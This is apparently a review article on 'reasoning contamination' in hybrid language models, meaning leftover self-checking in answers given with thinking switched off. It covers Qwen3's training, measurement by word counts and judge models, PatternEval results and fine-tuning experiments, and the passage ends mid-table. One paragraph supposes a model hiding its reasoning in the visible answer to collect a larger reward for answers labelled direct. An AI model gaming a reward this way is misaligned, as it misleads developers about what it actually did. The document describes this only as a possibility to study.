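# Reasoning contamination after post-training: how reasoning training changes a model's direct answers, and how the traces are removed

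## How one model comes to have a thinking mode and a direct mode

Many current language models can answer in two ways. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought, in which it explores, checks and revises, before it gives its answer. In direct mode, it should answer without one, which is faster and cheaper. Usually one network handles both modes, and the separation is incomplete. In direct mode, such models often write more than expected and interrupt themselves with "wait" or "hmm". A trace of long reasoning in a direct answer is called a reasoning residue, or in some papers reasoning leakage or thinking leakage. The proposed cause is reasoning contamination, in which training on long reasoning changes weights (the network's adjustable numbers, also called parameters) and internal representations that direct answers also use. Most of the evidence comes from open models of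 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Post-training

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Qwen3, a family of open models that many of the experiments use, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens at this stage (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*). The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows, in shorter rounds that teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions and, in recent years, reason at length.

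Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of the response slightly more probable given the tokens before it. A model trained on long reasoning traces therefore learns their style, including interjections like "hmm", as well as their mathematics.

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model writes several responses to a question, a simple program compares each final answer with the known one, and training shifts the weights toward the responses that scored well. GRPO, the usual method, scores each response against the others for the same question. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of five responses are right, the average is 0.4. The right responses score 0.6 above the average and become more probable, while the wrong ones score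 0.4 below it and become less probable. (GRPO normally also divides by the spread of the scores.) Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used five responses to each of 256 questions per step. The reward depends only on the final answer and not on the length of the reasoning, so whatever way of writing tends to end in right answers becomes more common.

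On hard questions, a model trained to reason often writes a long chain of thought. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, working on a contest problem about a triangle inscribed in a circle. The model restates the task ("Okay, so I need to solve this geometry problem"), works forward, interrupts itself with "Hmm", goes back with "Wait", and only then reaches a length of 100/13 and the final answer 113. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, Zhu and colleagues found that responses in Qwen3's thinking mode averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens, with 120 to 130 words and phrases like "wait" per response.

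### One set of weights, two prompts

A hybrid model offers both modes from a single set of weights. Examples include Qwen3, Gemini, gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1. When a user switches modes in a model like Qwen3, only the prompt changes.

Qwen3 has two switches for thinking. The user can type a control token, /think or /no_think, into a message, and if a conversation contains several, the last one applies. A developer can instead turn thinking off in the software that formats the prompt. The software then starts the model's turn with an empty think block, which is an opening tag and a closing tag with no thinking between them. Because the block is already closed, the most likely continuation is the answer.

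The empty block works because training made it a signal to answer directly. All the weights that produce long traces stay in use. Qwen's *Quickstart* nevertheless describes the software switch as strict and as bringing the model into line with the earlier Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which had no thinking mode, a claim that can be tested.

With its 2507 releases, Qwen returned to separate models, one for direct answers only and one for thinking only, citing community input and further research. The later Qwen3.5 is a hybrid again. It uses thinking mode by default, and Qwen directs developers to a software setting to turn thinking off, since the model does not officially support the typed control tokens.

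### Qwen3 learned to reason first

The Qwen Team post-trained its flagship Qwen3 models in four stages. The first stage, a "cold start", was SFT on long chains of thought. The team collected mathematics, code, logic and science problems with known answers, removed those that an older model could solve without a chain of thought, and had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write candidate solutions. It kept this stage short because it wanted to instill only the basic reasoning patterns. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 checkable problems. Over 170 steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

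Only after that did the team deliberately train direct answering, in a stage it calls thinking mode fusion. This stage was another round of SFT, on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. To avoid damaging the model's reasoning, the team produced the thinking examples by having the model from the previous stage answer the cold-start questions and then filtering the results. The direct examples included coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing and role-play, and each had /no_think in the prompt and an empty think block at the start of the response. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task and, among other things, rewarded the model for obeying the control tokens.

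Direct mode was thus added to weights that reasoning training had already shaped. As a side effect, Qwen3 can answer from unfinished reasoning when developers cut its thinking off partway, although the team never trained it to do so. This may mean that the two modes are closer to ends of a range than to separate programs.

Most of the experiments, however, use smaller Qwen3 models. The team made the versions from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They first trained each small model on responses that its teachers had generated in both modes. The small model then generated its own responses, in one mode or the other, and training moved its token probabilities toward the teacher's. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the flagships and the smaller models. A residue in Qwen3-8B may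 therefore have been copied from its teacher or have arisen during distillation, and tests on the small model alone cannot show which.

### What counts as a residue

On the geometry problem above, for example, Qwen3-8B was in direct mode, with the think block empty, but it wrote "Wait — this is not correct" in the middle of its visible solution and then gave a wrong final answer, 51.

"Leakage" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues use it for something visible in the text. Zhu and colleagues, and Liu and Honavar (2026) in *Thinking Leakage*, use it to mean that a model gets more answers right after further training in direct mode partly because it draws on reasoning it already had in thinking mode. The first kind can occur without the second. For example, a model can write "wait" in a direct answer without any rise in its score.

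A model with no training on long reasoning will still set out a calculation line by line, especially when the prompt asks for it, as the geometry example does with "Please reason step by step". Ordinary step-by-step working is therefore not a residue. A long chain of thought differs from it by repeatedly going back to check or revise earlier steps. Because the two can be hard to tell apart, researchers compare a hybrid's direct mode with a model that has no thinking mode. Wang and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged about 700 tokens per answer on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and produced no reflection words (words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" that signal self-checking). The comparison is imperfect because the older model also solves fewer of the problems. The direct-only Qwen3 model from the 2507 release would be a worse standard. Qwen warns that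 it may write a chain of thought unprompted on complex tasks, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, trace it back to a hybrid.

Overlong reasoning in thinking mode is a separate problem from reasoning contamination. A model that spends thousands of tokens on a simple sum wastes money, but the user did ask for reasoning. Benchmark contamination is even less related, despite the name. It happens when test questions get into the training data and the model scores well because it has seen them, whereas reasoning contamination could occur without any test questions in the training data. The Qwen Team guarded against benchmark contamination by dropping cold-start responses that looked too similar to its validation questions.

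### Measuring it in the text

Answer length, the average number of tokens per response, is the easiest measure but the least precise, because some models are simply wordy. Like Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has no thinking mode, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it averaged 2,364 tokens on MATH500, more than three times Qwen2.5's figure, and used only seven reflection words in the entire run.

Counting reflection words per answer measures self-checking more directly than length does. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues use the count to complement length, which they treat as a measure of verbosity only. Word lists differ between groups. Zhu and colleagues also count "actually", "no" at the start of a sentence, and "let me" before verbs such as "check" or "verify". Liu and Honavar divide by tokens instead of answers, so that a response does not score high merely for being long. *Demystifying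 Hybrid Thinking* gives totals for a whole evaluation, and these are unstable. The total for Qwen3-8B in direct mode on MATH500 is 646 in one table and 113 in another. Numbers from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Any word list will also miss checks phrased in other words, and will count a harmless "alternatively" that introduces a second method.

A judge model can recognise a check whatever words the answer uses. Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, sort responses into no reasoning, explicit reasoning (inside the think block) and implicit reasoning (the block is empty, but the visible answer contains a chain of thought or reflection). The implicit category is broad enough to include ordinary working, and they report that the judge put 92 to 100 percent of Qwen3's direct answers in it. But 113 reflection words over 500 problems leave at least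 three-quarters of the answers with none, so the judge must have based most of those labels on something else. *Path-Lock Expert* describes the same percentages as covering only responses that the word count had already flagged, which would leave the others unjudged. The judge did return "no reasoning" for a control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which supports its labels because that model's 700-token answers presumably show some working.

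The differences show in an invented example, where a model in direct mode is asked what seven tickets at 12 euros cost with a 10 percent discount. It writes: "Seven tickets at 12 euros cost 84 euros. The discount is 10 percent, or 8.40 euros. Wait, let me check that the discount covers all seven tickets. It does. The total is 75.60 euros." The table gives scores for this answer and two rewrites. The short list contains "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and the long list is the one Zhu and colleagues use. The verdicts are guesses at what a judge would return.

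| Version | Words | Short list | Long list | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 34 | 1 | 2 | Implicit reasoning |
| Check deleted | 21 | 0 | 0 | None, or implicit |
| Check replaced by a closing "Ninety percent of 84 is also 75.60, so the result holds" | 32 | 0 | 0 | Implicit reasoning |

Both lists miss the reworded check, even though it is still a check. Deleting the check leaves only ordinary working, which a judge might still count as reasoning.

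Zhu and colleagues also use a different kind of judge, the original model before their own training. For a response $y$ they compute how much better each token fits a thinking prompt than a direct one, averaged over the response:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\left[\log \pi_0(y_t \mid \text{thinking prompt}, y_{<t})-\log \pi_0(y_t \mid \text{direct prompt}, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model assigns to a token. A positive value means that the text looks more like thinking mode. The researchers then pair responses from the newly trained model with the original's direct answers and report how often the new response has the higher value, counting ties as half. Computing this "think win rate" requires no word list. But the original model's direct answers score 50 percent by construction, so the rate cannot detect reasoning traces that those answers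 already contained.

### How a residue arises

Some of the reasoning that appears in direct answers is left over from the original training. Long traces supply most of the tokens in a mixed training set, even when the number of examples is equal. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another hybrid model, reports that thinking tokens outnumbered direct ones by about 13 to 1 when every prompt had one response of each kind. Its developers observed that thinking data can dominate joint training, so that the model writes thinking-style responses when the user has asked for direct ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the strong training signal from long traces similarly interferes with learning to answer briefly. They call this interpretation plausible but have not tested it separately.

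Developers train finished hybrid models further in direct mode, hoping for better answers with little compute, but this can add more reasoning to the direct answers. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and a reward that checked only the final answer, its direct answers on AIME problems grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Liu and Honavar also found a drift toward thinking mode after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

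A reward can also encourage a model to disguise its reasoning. Suppose a developer lets the model choose its mode and gives a larger reward for a correct answer labelled direct, because direct answers take less compute. The model can earn the larger reward by leaving the think block empty and reasoning in the visible answer. That would be reward hacking: earning a reward without doing what the developer meant it to encourage. This differs only slightly from plain direct-mode training, where a reward for correctness alone also favours longer reasoning wherever it gets more answers right, but the direct label earns no extra reward.

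Each cause needs a different comparison. Testing the model before and after later training shows what that training added, and a second run without the bonus would show the bonus's effect. To isolate what the original training left behind, a researcher would need an otherwise identical model that had never learned long reasoning. Released hybrids don't come with one, so researchers have to compare them with an older related model instead.

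## What released models do when thinking is switched off

Wang and colleagues gave the same questions to Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model, in direct mode and to the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The questions came from MATH500, the 2024 AIME contest (AIME24) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The last column of the table gives the number of reflection words over the whole evaluation.

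| Questions | Model and mode | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5 | 59.9 | 703 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3, direct | 82.9 | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3, thinking | 92.8 | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| AIME24 | Qwen2.5 | 6.7 | 1,729 | 0 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3, direct | 24.0 | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME24 | Qwen3, thinking | 63.3 | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5 | 30.2 | 775 | 0 |
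| GPQA | Qwen3, direct | 47.9 | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Qwen3, thinking | 59.1 | 7,451 | 66,152 |

(The paper's running text gives the 646 for AIME24, but in its table that number belongs to MATH500.)

Turning thinking off removes about 99 percent of the reflection words and 64 to 82 percent of the tokens. But Qwen3's direct answers are still about a third longer than Qwen2.5's on MATH500 and more than twice as long on AIME24, and they contain words that never appear in Qwen2.5's answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two modes are only partly separate.

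### How much self-checking is left

The totals in the table cover ten answers to each question, so they make reflection words look more common than they are. The number of answers follows from *Path-Lock Expert*, where the same group reports averages per answer. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode on MATH500, one paper gives a total of 97,998 reflection words and the other an average of 19.60 per answer, which implies 5,000 answers to 500 problems. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3-8B in direct mode averaged 0.13 reflection words per answer on MATH500 and 0.61 on AIME24. At least 87 percent of its MATH500 answers therefore had none.

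Estimates for Qwen3-4B vary widely. *Path-Lock Expert* reports 0.12 reflection words per direct answer on MATH500 and 2.54 on AIME24 in one evaluation, but 0.04 and 0.17 in another. The second evaluation may include results from another model, because its thinking-mode results for MATH500 are identical to those of Qwen3-8B in the table above. On the full MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.003 reflection words per direct answer. Visible self-checking in direct mode is therefore rare on easier questions. It is more common on hard mathematics in some evaluations, but there is no stable estimate of how common.

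Answer length also varied between evaluations. Qwen3-4B's direct answers on AIME24 averaged 4,636 tokens in one of the group's evaluations, 5,022 in another and 12,506 in a third. Answers in the third evaluation averaged only 0.17 reflection words, so most of the extra text was probably not self-checking. A higher cap on answer length might explain the extra length, since a model stuck repeating itself continues until it reaches the cap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, averaged 7,154 tokens on AIME24 in Wang and colleagues' tests, well above Qwen3-8B's average in direct mode.

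With thinking off, larger Qwen3 models seem to write less. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports results for four sizes. Average length on AIME 2024 fell from 4,068 tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model to 2,511 for the 32-billion one. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, it fell from 1,288 to 605. The 32-billion model's average there is below the 775 tokens that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged in Wang and colleagues' GPQA test. This is only a hint that the extra length of direct answers could be largely a feature of small models, because the two evaluations may have used different prompts and settings.

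### Is reasoning training the cause?

Even a stable difference between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 would not show that reasoning training caused it, because the models are a generation apart and also differ in their pretraining data and the rest of their post-training. Better pretraining improves a model's chemistry knowledge and reduces its algebra mistakes, whatever style it answers in. *Path-Lock Expert* itself warns against comparing accuracy between models with different post-training histories.

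The accuracy gap is the weakest part of the comparison because the score of the baseline model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, varies within the paper. On MATH500 it is 59.9 percent in the table above but about 75 percent in two other tables. With the higher score, Qwen3-8B's lead in direct mode shrinks from 23 points to about 8. On AIME24 the baseline score is 6.7 percent in one place and 13.3 percent in another, and the higher score reduces the lead from 17 points to 11. The remaining lead could come from leftover reasoning, better pretraining, or both.

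Reflection words are better evidence, since it is hard to see why more knowledge of chemistry would make a model write "wait". Pretraining could still contribute. Newer text collections may contain more worked solutions, including some that reasoning models wrote, and a model could learn the habit there. The comparison therefore supports a modest claim: Qwen3's direct mode occasionally contains open self-checking that the older model almost never produces. ("Almost", because Wang and colleagues counted 18 reflection words from Qwen2.5 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU.)

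### What the judge model saw

The judge model's verdicts are far more dramatic than the word counts. These are the percentages that Wang and colleagues report for "implicit reasoning" in the direct answers of three sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98 | 98 | 98 |

At face value, nearly every direct answer contains displaced reasoning, and size makes no difference. (All the percentages are even numbers, as are the nine for thinking mode, which suggests that the judge read about 50 answers in each setting.)

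Most direct answers contain no reflection words, so either the judge counted ordinary working as reasoning or it read only answers that the word count had already flagged. If it read only flagged answers, the percentages would show that an answer with "wait" in it usually contains some reasoning, but they couldn't be used to estimate how many direct answers do.

In *Path-Lock Expert*, the control model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was judged to show "no reasoning", but that verdict may reflect its lack of think tags rather than how it answers. The definition of implicit reasoning requires an empty think block, which Qwen2.5 does not write. If the judge was given the raw responses, the tags alone could have distinguished Qwen2.5 from Qwen3. An easy check would be to remove the tags from Qwen3's answers, or add an empty block to Qwen2.5's, and judge them again.

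The prompt is also a problem. If every question included the request for step-by-step reasoning that appears in the geometry example, the judge was checking for reasoning that the user had asked for.

### Ordinary working is nearly universal in mathematics

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still reason before their final answer when thinking is turned off. The researchers tested three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They turned thinking off for all but Gemini-3-Flash, where they set it to its minimum. The judge, GPT-5.5, was given only the question and the text before the final answer, and was not told which model or setting had produced it. It checked for at least one step of inference, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Restating the question or asserting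 a relevant fact did not count. Five people labelled a sample of 600 outputs by the same rules and agreed with the judge 98.8 percent of the time on average.

With thinking off, the judge found inference in 5 percent of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46 percent of answers to multiple-choice questions and 99.7 percent of answers to open-ended mathematics problems. One problem is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. In direct mode, Qwen3-32B calls the width *W*, uses the Pythagorean theorem to find that *W* is 5 and gives the area as 50, with no hesitation or backtracking in the text. The judge is right to count this as inference, but a textbook solution would look the same.

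Ordinary working alone would therefore produce a rate close to 100 percent on MATH500 or AIME24, so such a rate is not evidence of a reasoning residue. GPQA is less clear-cut because its questions are multiple-choice, but ordinary working could still explain much of the rate there. In the four models they analysed by subject, Lei and colleagues found inference in 60 to 86 percent of answers to MMLU's science and mathematics questions, which also offer four choices.

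The form of a question matters even when its content stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two ways. Qwen3-32B had to classify a proposed answer as correct or incorrect in one version, and produce the answer without options in the other.

| Form of the question | Answers with visible inference (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 36.9 | 78.9 |
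| Multiple choice | 87.0 | 77.8 |
| Open-ended | 90.1 | 52.6 |

With the same weights, changing the question to a yes-or-no check removed visible inference from half of the answers without lowering accuracy, though yes-or-no questions are also easier to guess. Comparisons of two models' direct modes therefore need questions of the same form, or the difference between benchmarks will outweigh the difference between models.

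Models differ even on questions of the same form. On MMLU's humanities questions, the judge found inference in 4 percent of Qwen3-32B's direct answers, 50 percent of Qwen3-235B's, 57 percent of Qwen3-4B's and 83 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Size does not explain this order. Differences in training probably do, but the experiment cannot identify which ones.

Lei and colleagues call the persistence of visible reasoning "thinking inertia", implying that it carries over from thinking mode. Their evidence does not establish this, because they did not test a model that had never learned long reasoning. Such a model might also write out its working for nearly every open-ended problem.

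### PatternEval: questions about images

In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a residue. They are a different group from the one behind *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, and most of them are at Tencent. Their benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 questions about images. Of these, 1,181 involve recognising or locating things, 579 involve reading text or charts, and 655 require knowledge or reasoning. The group tested 25 model configurations, each with thinking on and off, including commercial models far larger than those in most of the other experiments.

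One judge model, Qwen3-Max, checked whether each answer was correct. Another, Seed-2.0-Pro, looked at the image and the answer for four kinds of failure:

- **Chain-of-thought leakage:** the answer contains drafts, self-corrections or a running account of the model's thinking.
- **Repetition:** the answer makes the same point again without need.
- **Contradiction:** the answer contains two incompatible claims and does not choose between them.
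- **Performative reasoning:** the answer has the form of an analysis but offers nothing that supports its conclusion.

All 25 configurations failed more often in direct mode, 17 of them by more than 20 percentage points. The table gives a selection, in percent of answers.

| Model | Any failure, direct | Any failure, thinking | Leakage, direct | Leakage, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49.6 | 1.0 | 47.4 | 0.1 |
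| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2 | 3.6 | 30.4 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.1 | 3.6 | 18.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3 | 4.2 | 25.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.0 | 4.8 | 25.8 | 0.4 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 6.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.7 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Kimi-K2.6 has the widest gap, 48.64 points, and nearly all of it is leakage. Averaged over the 25 configurations, 31 percent of direct answers had some failure and 22 percent had leakage, so leakage occurred in about seven of every ten failing answers. In thinking mode, leakage averaged 3 percent. The judge counts a contradiction inside leaked reasoning as leakage only, which makes leakage look somewhat more dominant than it is.

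GPT-5 Nano is an exception. More than a third of its direct answers failed, but only 2 percent had leakage, and most of the failures were performative reasoning. A gap between the modes can therefore have causes other than reasoning residue, so the leakage columns are the ones to use for measuring that residue.

As Qwen3.5 models increased in size from 4 to 397 billion parameters, accuracy in direct mode rose from 46 to 62 percent and leakage in thinking mode fell from 11 to 3 percent. Leakage in direct mode hardly changed, going from 28 to 26 percent. The low rates for GPT-5.5 and Seed-2.0-Pro show that this leakage can be fixed, or at least hidden from this judge, but their developers' methods are not public.

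Failures are also more common on questions that require reasoning. In direct mode, Kimi-K2.6 failed on 88 percent of the reasoning questions but only 3 percent of those that asked it to recognise the content of an image. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 63 percent and 6 percent, respectively. This fits the pattern in *Thinking Inertia*, where reasoning appears in the answer mainly when the model has something to compute.

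### How far to trust the PatternEval gap

PatternEval is a stress test. The Tencent group ran models on a large pool of questions, looked for recurring failures and then collected more questions of the same kind. The group acknowledges that, because they chose the questions to provoke failures, the benchmark does not measure how often models leak reasoning in normal use.

The selection of questions also affects the gap between the modes. When the group looked for failures, it paid particular attention to difficult answers from direct mode. Questions chosen because direct mode does badly on them will make it look worse than thinking mode, even if the gap is smaller on other questions. The size of the gap, including the 48.64 points, is therefore specific to this set.

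Part of the gap also follows from how the group scored the answers. In thinking mode, the judge saw only the final response, so the words "wait, let me look again" count as leakage in a direct answer but not in a think block. This rule is sensible for judging what users see, but it means the gap measures where the reasoning appears. A model with no reasoning training could also show a gap if its direct answers contained enough narration.

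PatternEval's definition of leakage lies between the two used in the text-only studies. It excludes a polished solution with steps labelled "Step 1" and "Step 2", which Lei and colleagues would count as inference, but includes phrases such as "let us analyze step by step", even when a tidy list follows. Assistants without a thinking mode may also write such phrases, and PatternEval has no such model as a control.

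The judge is fairly reliable on leakage. The group had people label 2,500 answers from versions of Hy3-Vision, a Tencent model, and compared several candidate judges with those labels. The judges' F1 scores were 90 to 95 percent for leakage and 82 to 88 for repetition, but only 56 to 63 for contradiction and 42 to 65 for performative reasoning. (F1 combines the share of a judge's alarms that are correct with the share of real failures it catches.) About 70 percent of the labelled answers were meant to contain a failure, far more than in the benchmark, and false alarms matter more when real failures are rarer. Seed-2.0-Pro also judged its own answers, which might partly explain its low failure rate, although the judge was just as lenient with GPT-5.5.

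Even so, PatternEval is the best evidence that something like a reasoning residue occurs in large commercial models as well as small open ones. The group later used the same four labels as a training signal in a method called PatternRL.

### Long answers from a model with no thinking mode

The Qwen3-VL results in PatternEval probably come from two separate models, since the paper elsewhere calls the direct one Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. If so, giving direct answers a model of their own did not stop the leakage. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of the direct-only models that Qwen released when it split its hybrids, raises the same question for text. It has no thinking mode to switch off, and *Path-Lock Expert* has these results for it:

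| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3 | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| MATH500 | 94.5 | 1,813 | 0.36 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.3 | 445 | 0.14 |
| MMLU-STEM | 87.5 | 296 | 0.05 |

On contest mathematics, the direct-only model behaves like a reasoning model. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports results for it and the hybrid Qwen3-4B under the same conditions. On AIME 2024, the direct-only model averaged 7,900 tokens and solved 60 percent of the problems. The hybrid averaged 7,200 tokens and solved 27 percent in direct mode, and averaged 18,000 tokens and solved 74 percent in thinking mode. On AIME 2025, the direct-only model wrote about a third more than the hybrid did in direct mode and again solved more than twice as many problems.

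The direct-only model gets most of the accuracy of thinking mode with less than half the tokens, which many users would welcome. But its answers are longer than a developer might expect from the term "non-thinking", so a developer who pays by the token could get a higher bill than expected.

The length of its answers also depends heavily on how it is tested. On GPQA-Diamond, it uses 445 tokens in the table but 4,800 in the other evaluation, where accuracy is 64 percent instead of 42. The most likely reason is that the prompts differed. One may have asked for little more than the letter of the right option, for example. A researcher who saw only one of these results could call it either a clean direct-answer model or a reasoning model, depending on which result it was.

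*Path-Lock Expert* also tried adding /no_think to the prompt, although the model has no such switch. On AIME24, answers shortened from 9,932 to 7,950 tokens and accuracy fell from 63 to 57 percent. On the other three sets, answers became slightly shorter and accuracy moved by no more than 0.3 points. The control token may have kept some of its meaning from the model's hybrid predecessor. Or the model may be treating "no think" as ordinary English, which paraphrasing the instruction would test.

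The origin of the long answers is just as uncertain. The model may have inherited them from its hybrid ancestor, as Wang and colleagues suspect, or Qwen may have later trained it in a way that rewarded longer reasoning. The model's outputs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

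## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the training data

Researchers can test whether long reasoning causes residues by training copies of one model on different data and comparing the copies' direct answers. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics problems.

### How quickly a model learns to check itself

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for mathematics problems. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 220,000 examples. The researchers combined a keyword list with a judge model to detect reflection in the models' answers to MATH500. In the Qwen2.5 models, the share of reflective answers rose from under 5 percent to about 75 percent after training on 8,000 examples.

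The models learned the style of the training examples before they became better at solving problems. Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 50 to 45 percent after 8,000 examples, and the model needed 16,000 examples to exceed its starting score. The smallest models never recovered. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24 percent to about 6 percent, and had reached only 15 percent after 220,000 examples.

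Luo and colleagues also tested the models on plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, which requires no mathematical insight. After training on the 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy dropped by 30 percent. Models trained on this little data often wrote "wait", restated the same equation, and then made the same kind of mistake again. A model trained on 64,000 examples checked its steps more effectively. Across the nine models, more data made answers shorter and more accurate. A word like "wait" is therefore weak evidence that a model is checking its work effectively, especially if the model is lightly trained.

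Luo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to three small Qwen2.5 models, with and without earlier training on 8,000 long reasoning traces. Even after reinforcement learning, the versions trained on the traces remained wordier and less accurate than those that had skipped them.

None of these models had a direct mode. Every training example contained long reasoning, so the models could not learn when to leave it out. The experiment shows how quickly models learn to produce long reasoning, but not whether they also start producing it in answers that are supposed to be direct.

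### The same model with and without thinking data

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each. The first copy's training data contained only thinking responses written by DeepSeek-R1. The second's contained only direct responses from NuminaMath, a collection of worked solutions. The third copy, a hybrid, was trained on both types in a ratio of about 5 to 4.

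On MATH500, the direct-only copy scored 53.10 percent and averaged 430 tokens per answer, while the hybrid copy in direct mode scored 77.42 percent and averaged 2,971 tokens. Adding thinking data made the direct answers almost seven times as long and 24 points more accurate. This is stronger evidence of contamination than any comparison between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, because the two copies started from the same weights.

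The hybrid's training set also contained fewer direct examples than the direct-only copy's, about 36,000 compared with 80,000, because all three training sets were the same size. Some of the hybrid's extra length may come from having fewer examples of brief answers.

The accuracy gain is also hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which model the copies started from. The description of the set-up names the base model, which has had no post-training, but the caption of the results table names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Elsewhere in the paper, the Instruct model scores about 75 percent on MATH500 with no extra training. If the copies started from it, training on the NuminaMath solutions lowered its accuracy, and the thinking data may mostly have prevented that loss.

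The hybrid's AIME24 result in direct mode, 5 percent with an average of 854 tokens, is probably an error. Both numbers are identical to those of a different model in the same paper, which was trained on 140,000 examples in two phases. If the result were correct, the residue would almost vanish on harder problems. A separate table, on the effect of system prompts, lists a model with the hybrid's MATH500 results and reports 23.3 percent and 5,744 tokens for it on AIME24. These numbers are more plausible for the hybrid, although that table labels the model as two-phase.

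The MATH500 result has a similar problem. The paper's experiment on data size includes another model trained on 80,000 mixed examples, whose thinking-mode answers average 4,539 tokens, the same as the hybrid's. But its direct answers average 1,086 tokens and score 63 percent. If this is the same model as the hybrid, thinking data made direct answers about two and a half times as long instead of seven. Direct answers got longer either way, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

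Developers of a larger system have also credited reasoning data with improving direct answers. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers a model that answers questions about images, and reports that training on a mixture that included long chains of thought raised its direct-mode performance by 5.67 percent on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Direct-mode performance fell by 1.1 percent on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images. The developers attribute the gains to the long chains of thought because the model had already trained on similar direct examples. That argument is reasonable but indirect, since the extra training itself could also have helped.

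### The number of direct examples

Wang and colleagues then varied the size of the training data, the share of direct examples, whether both modes used the same questions, and the order of training. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated most of the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Qwen's direct answers on MATH500 fell from an average of 2,214 tokens after training on 20,000 examples to 776 after 140,000, compared with 609 for the original model. Wang and colleagues conclude that reliable switching needs roughly 140,000 examples. Luo and colleagues' models learned to reflect from 8,000, so a model may need far less data to learn to reflect than to learn when to suppress reflection.

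The improvement was largely limited to mathematics, the subject of the training data. On the science questions in GPQA, direct answers shortened only from 5,503 to 4,583 tokens, while the original model averaged 977. A developer who tested only mathematics would think the modes were nearly separate.

In the experiment on the share of direct examples, Wang and colleagues kept the total at 80,000 and changed the ratio. The table combines those runs with the ones on data size and sorts them by the number of direct examples, which follows from the totals and ratios. (The paper calls the 5:4 sets "1:1".)

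| Total examples | Thinking : direct | Direct examples | Direct tokens, MATH500 | Direct tokens, AIME24 | Thinking examples | Thinking accuracy, AIME24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5:4 | 9,000 | 2,214 | 5,654 | 11,000 | 18.3 |
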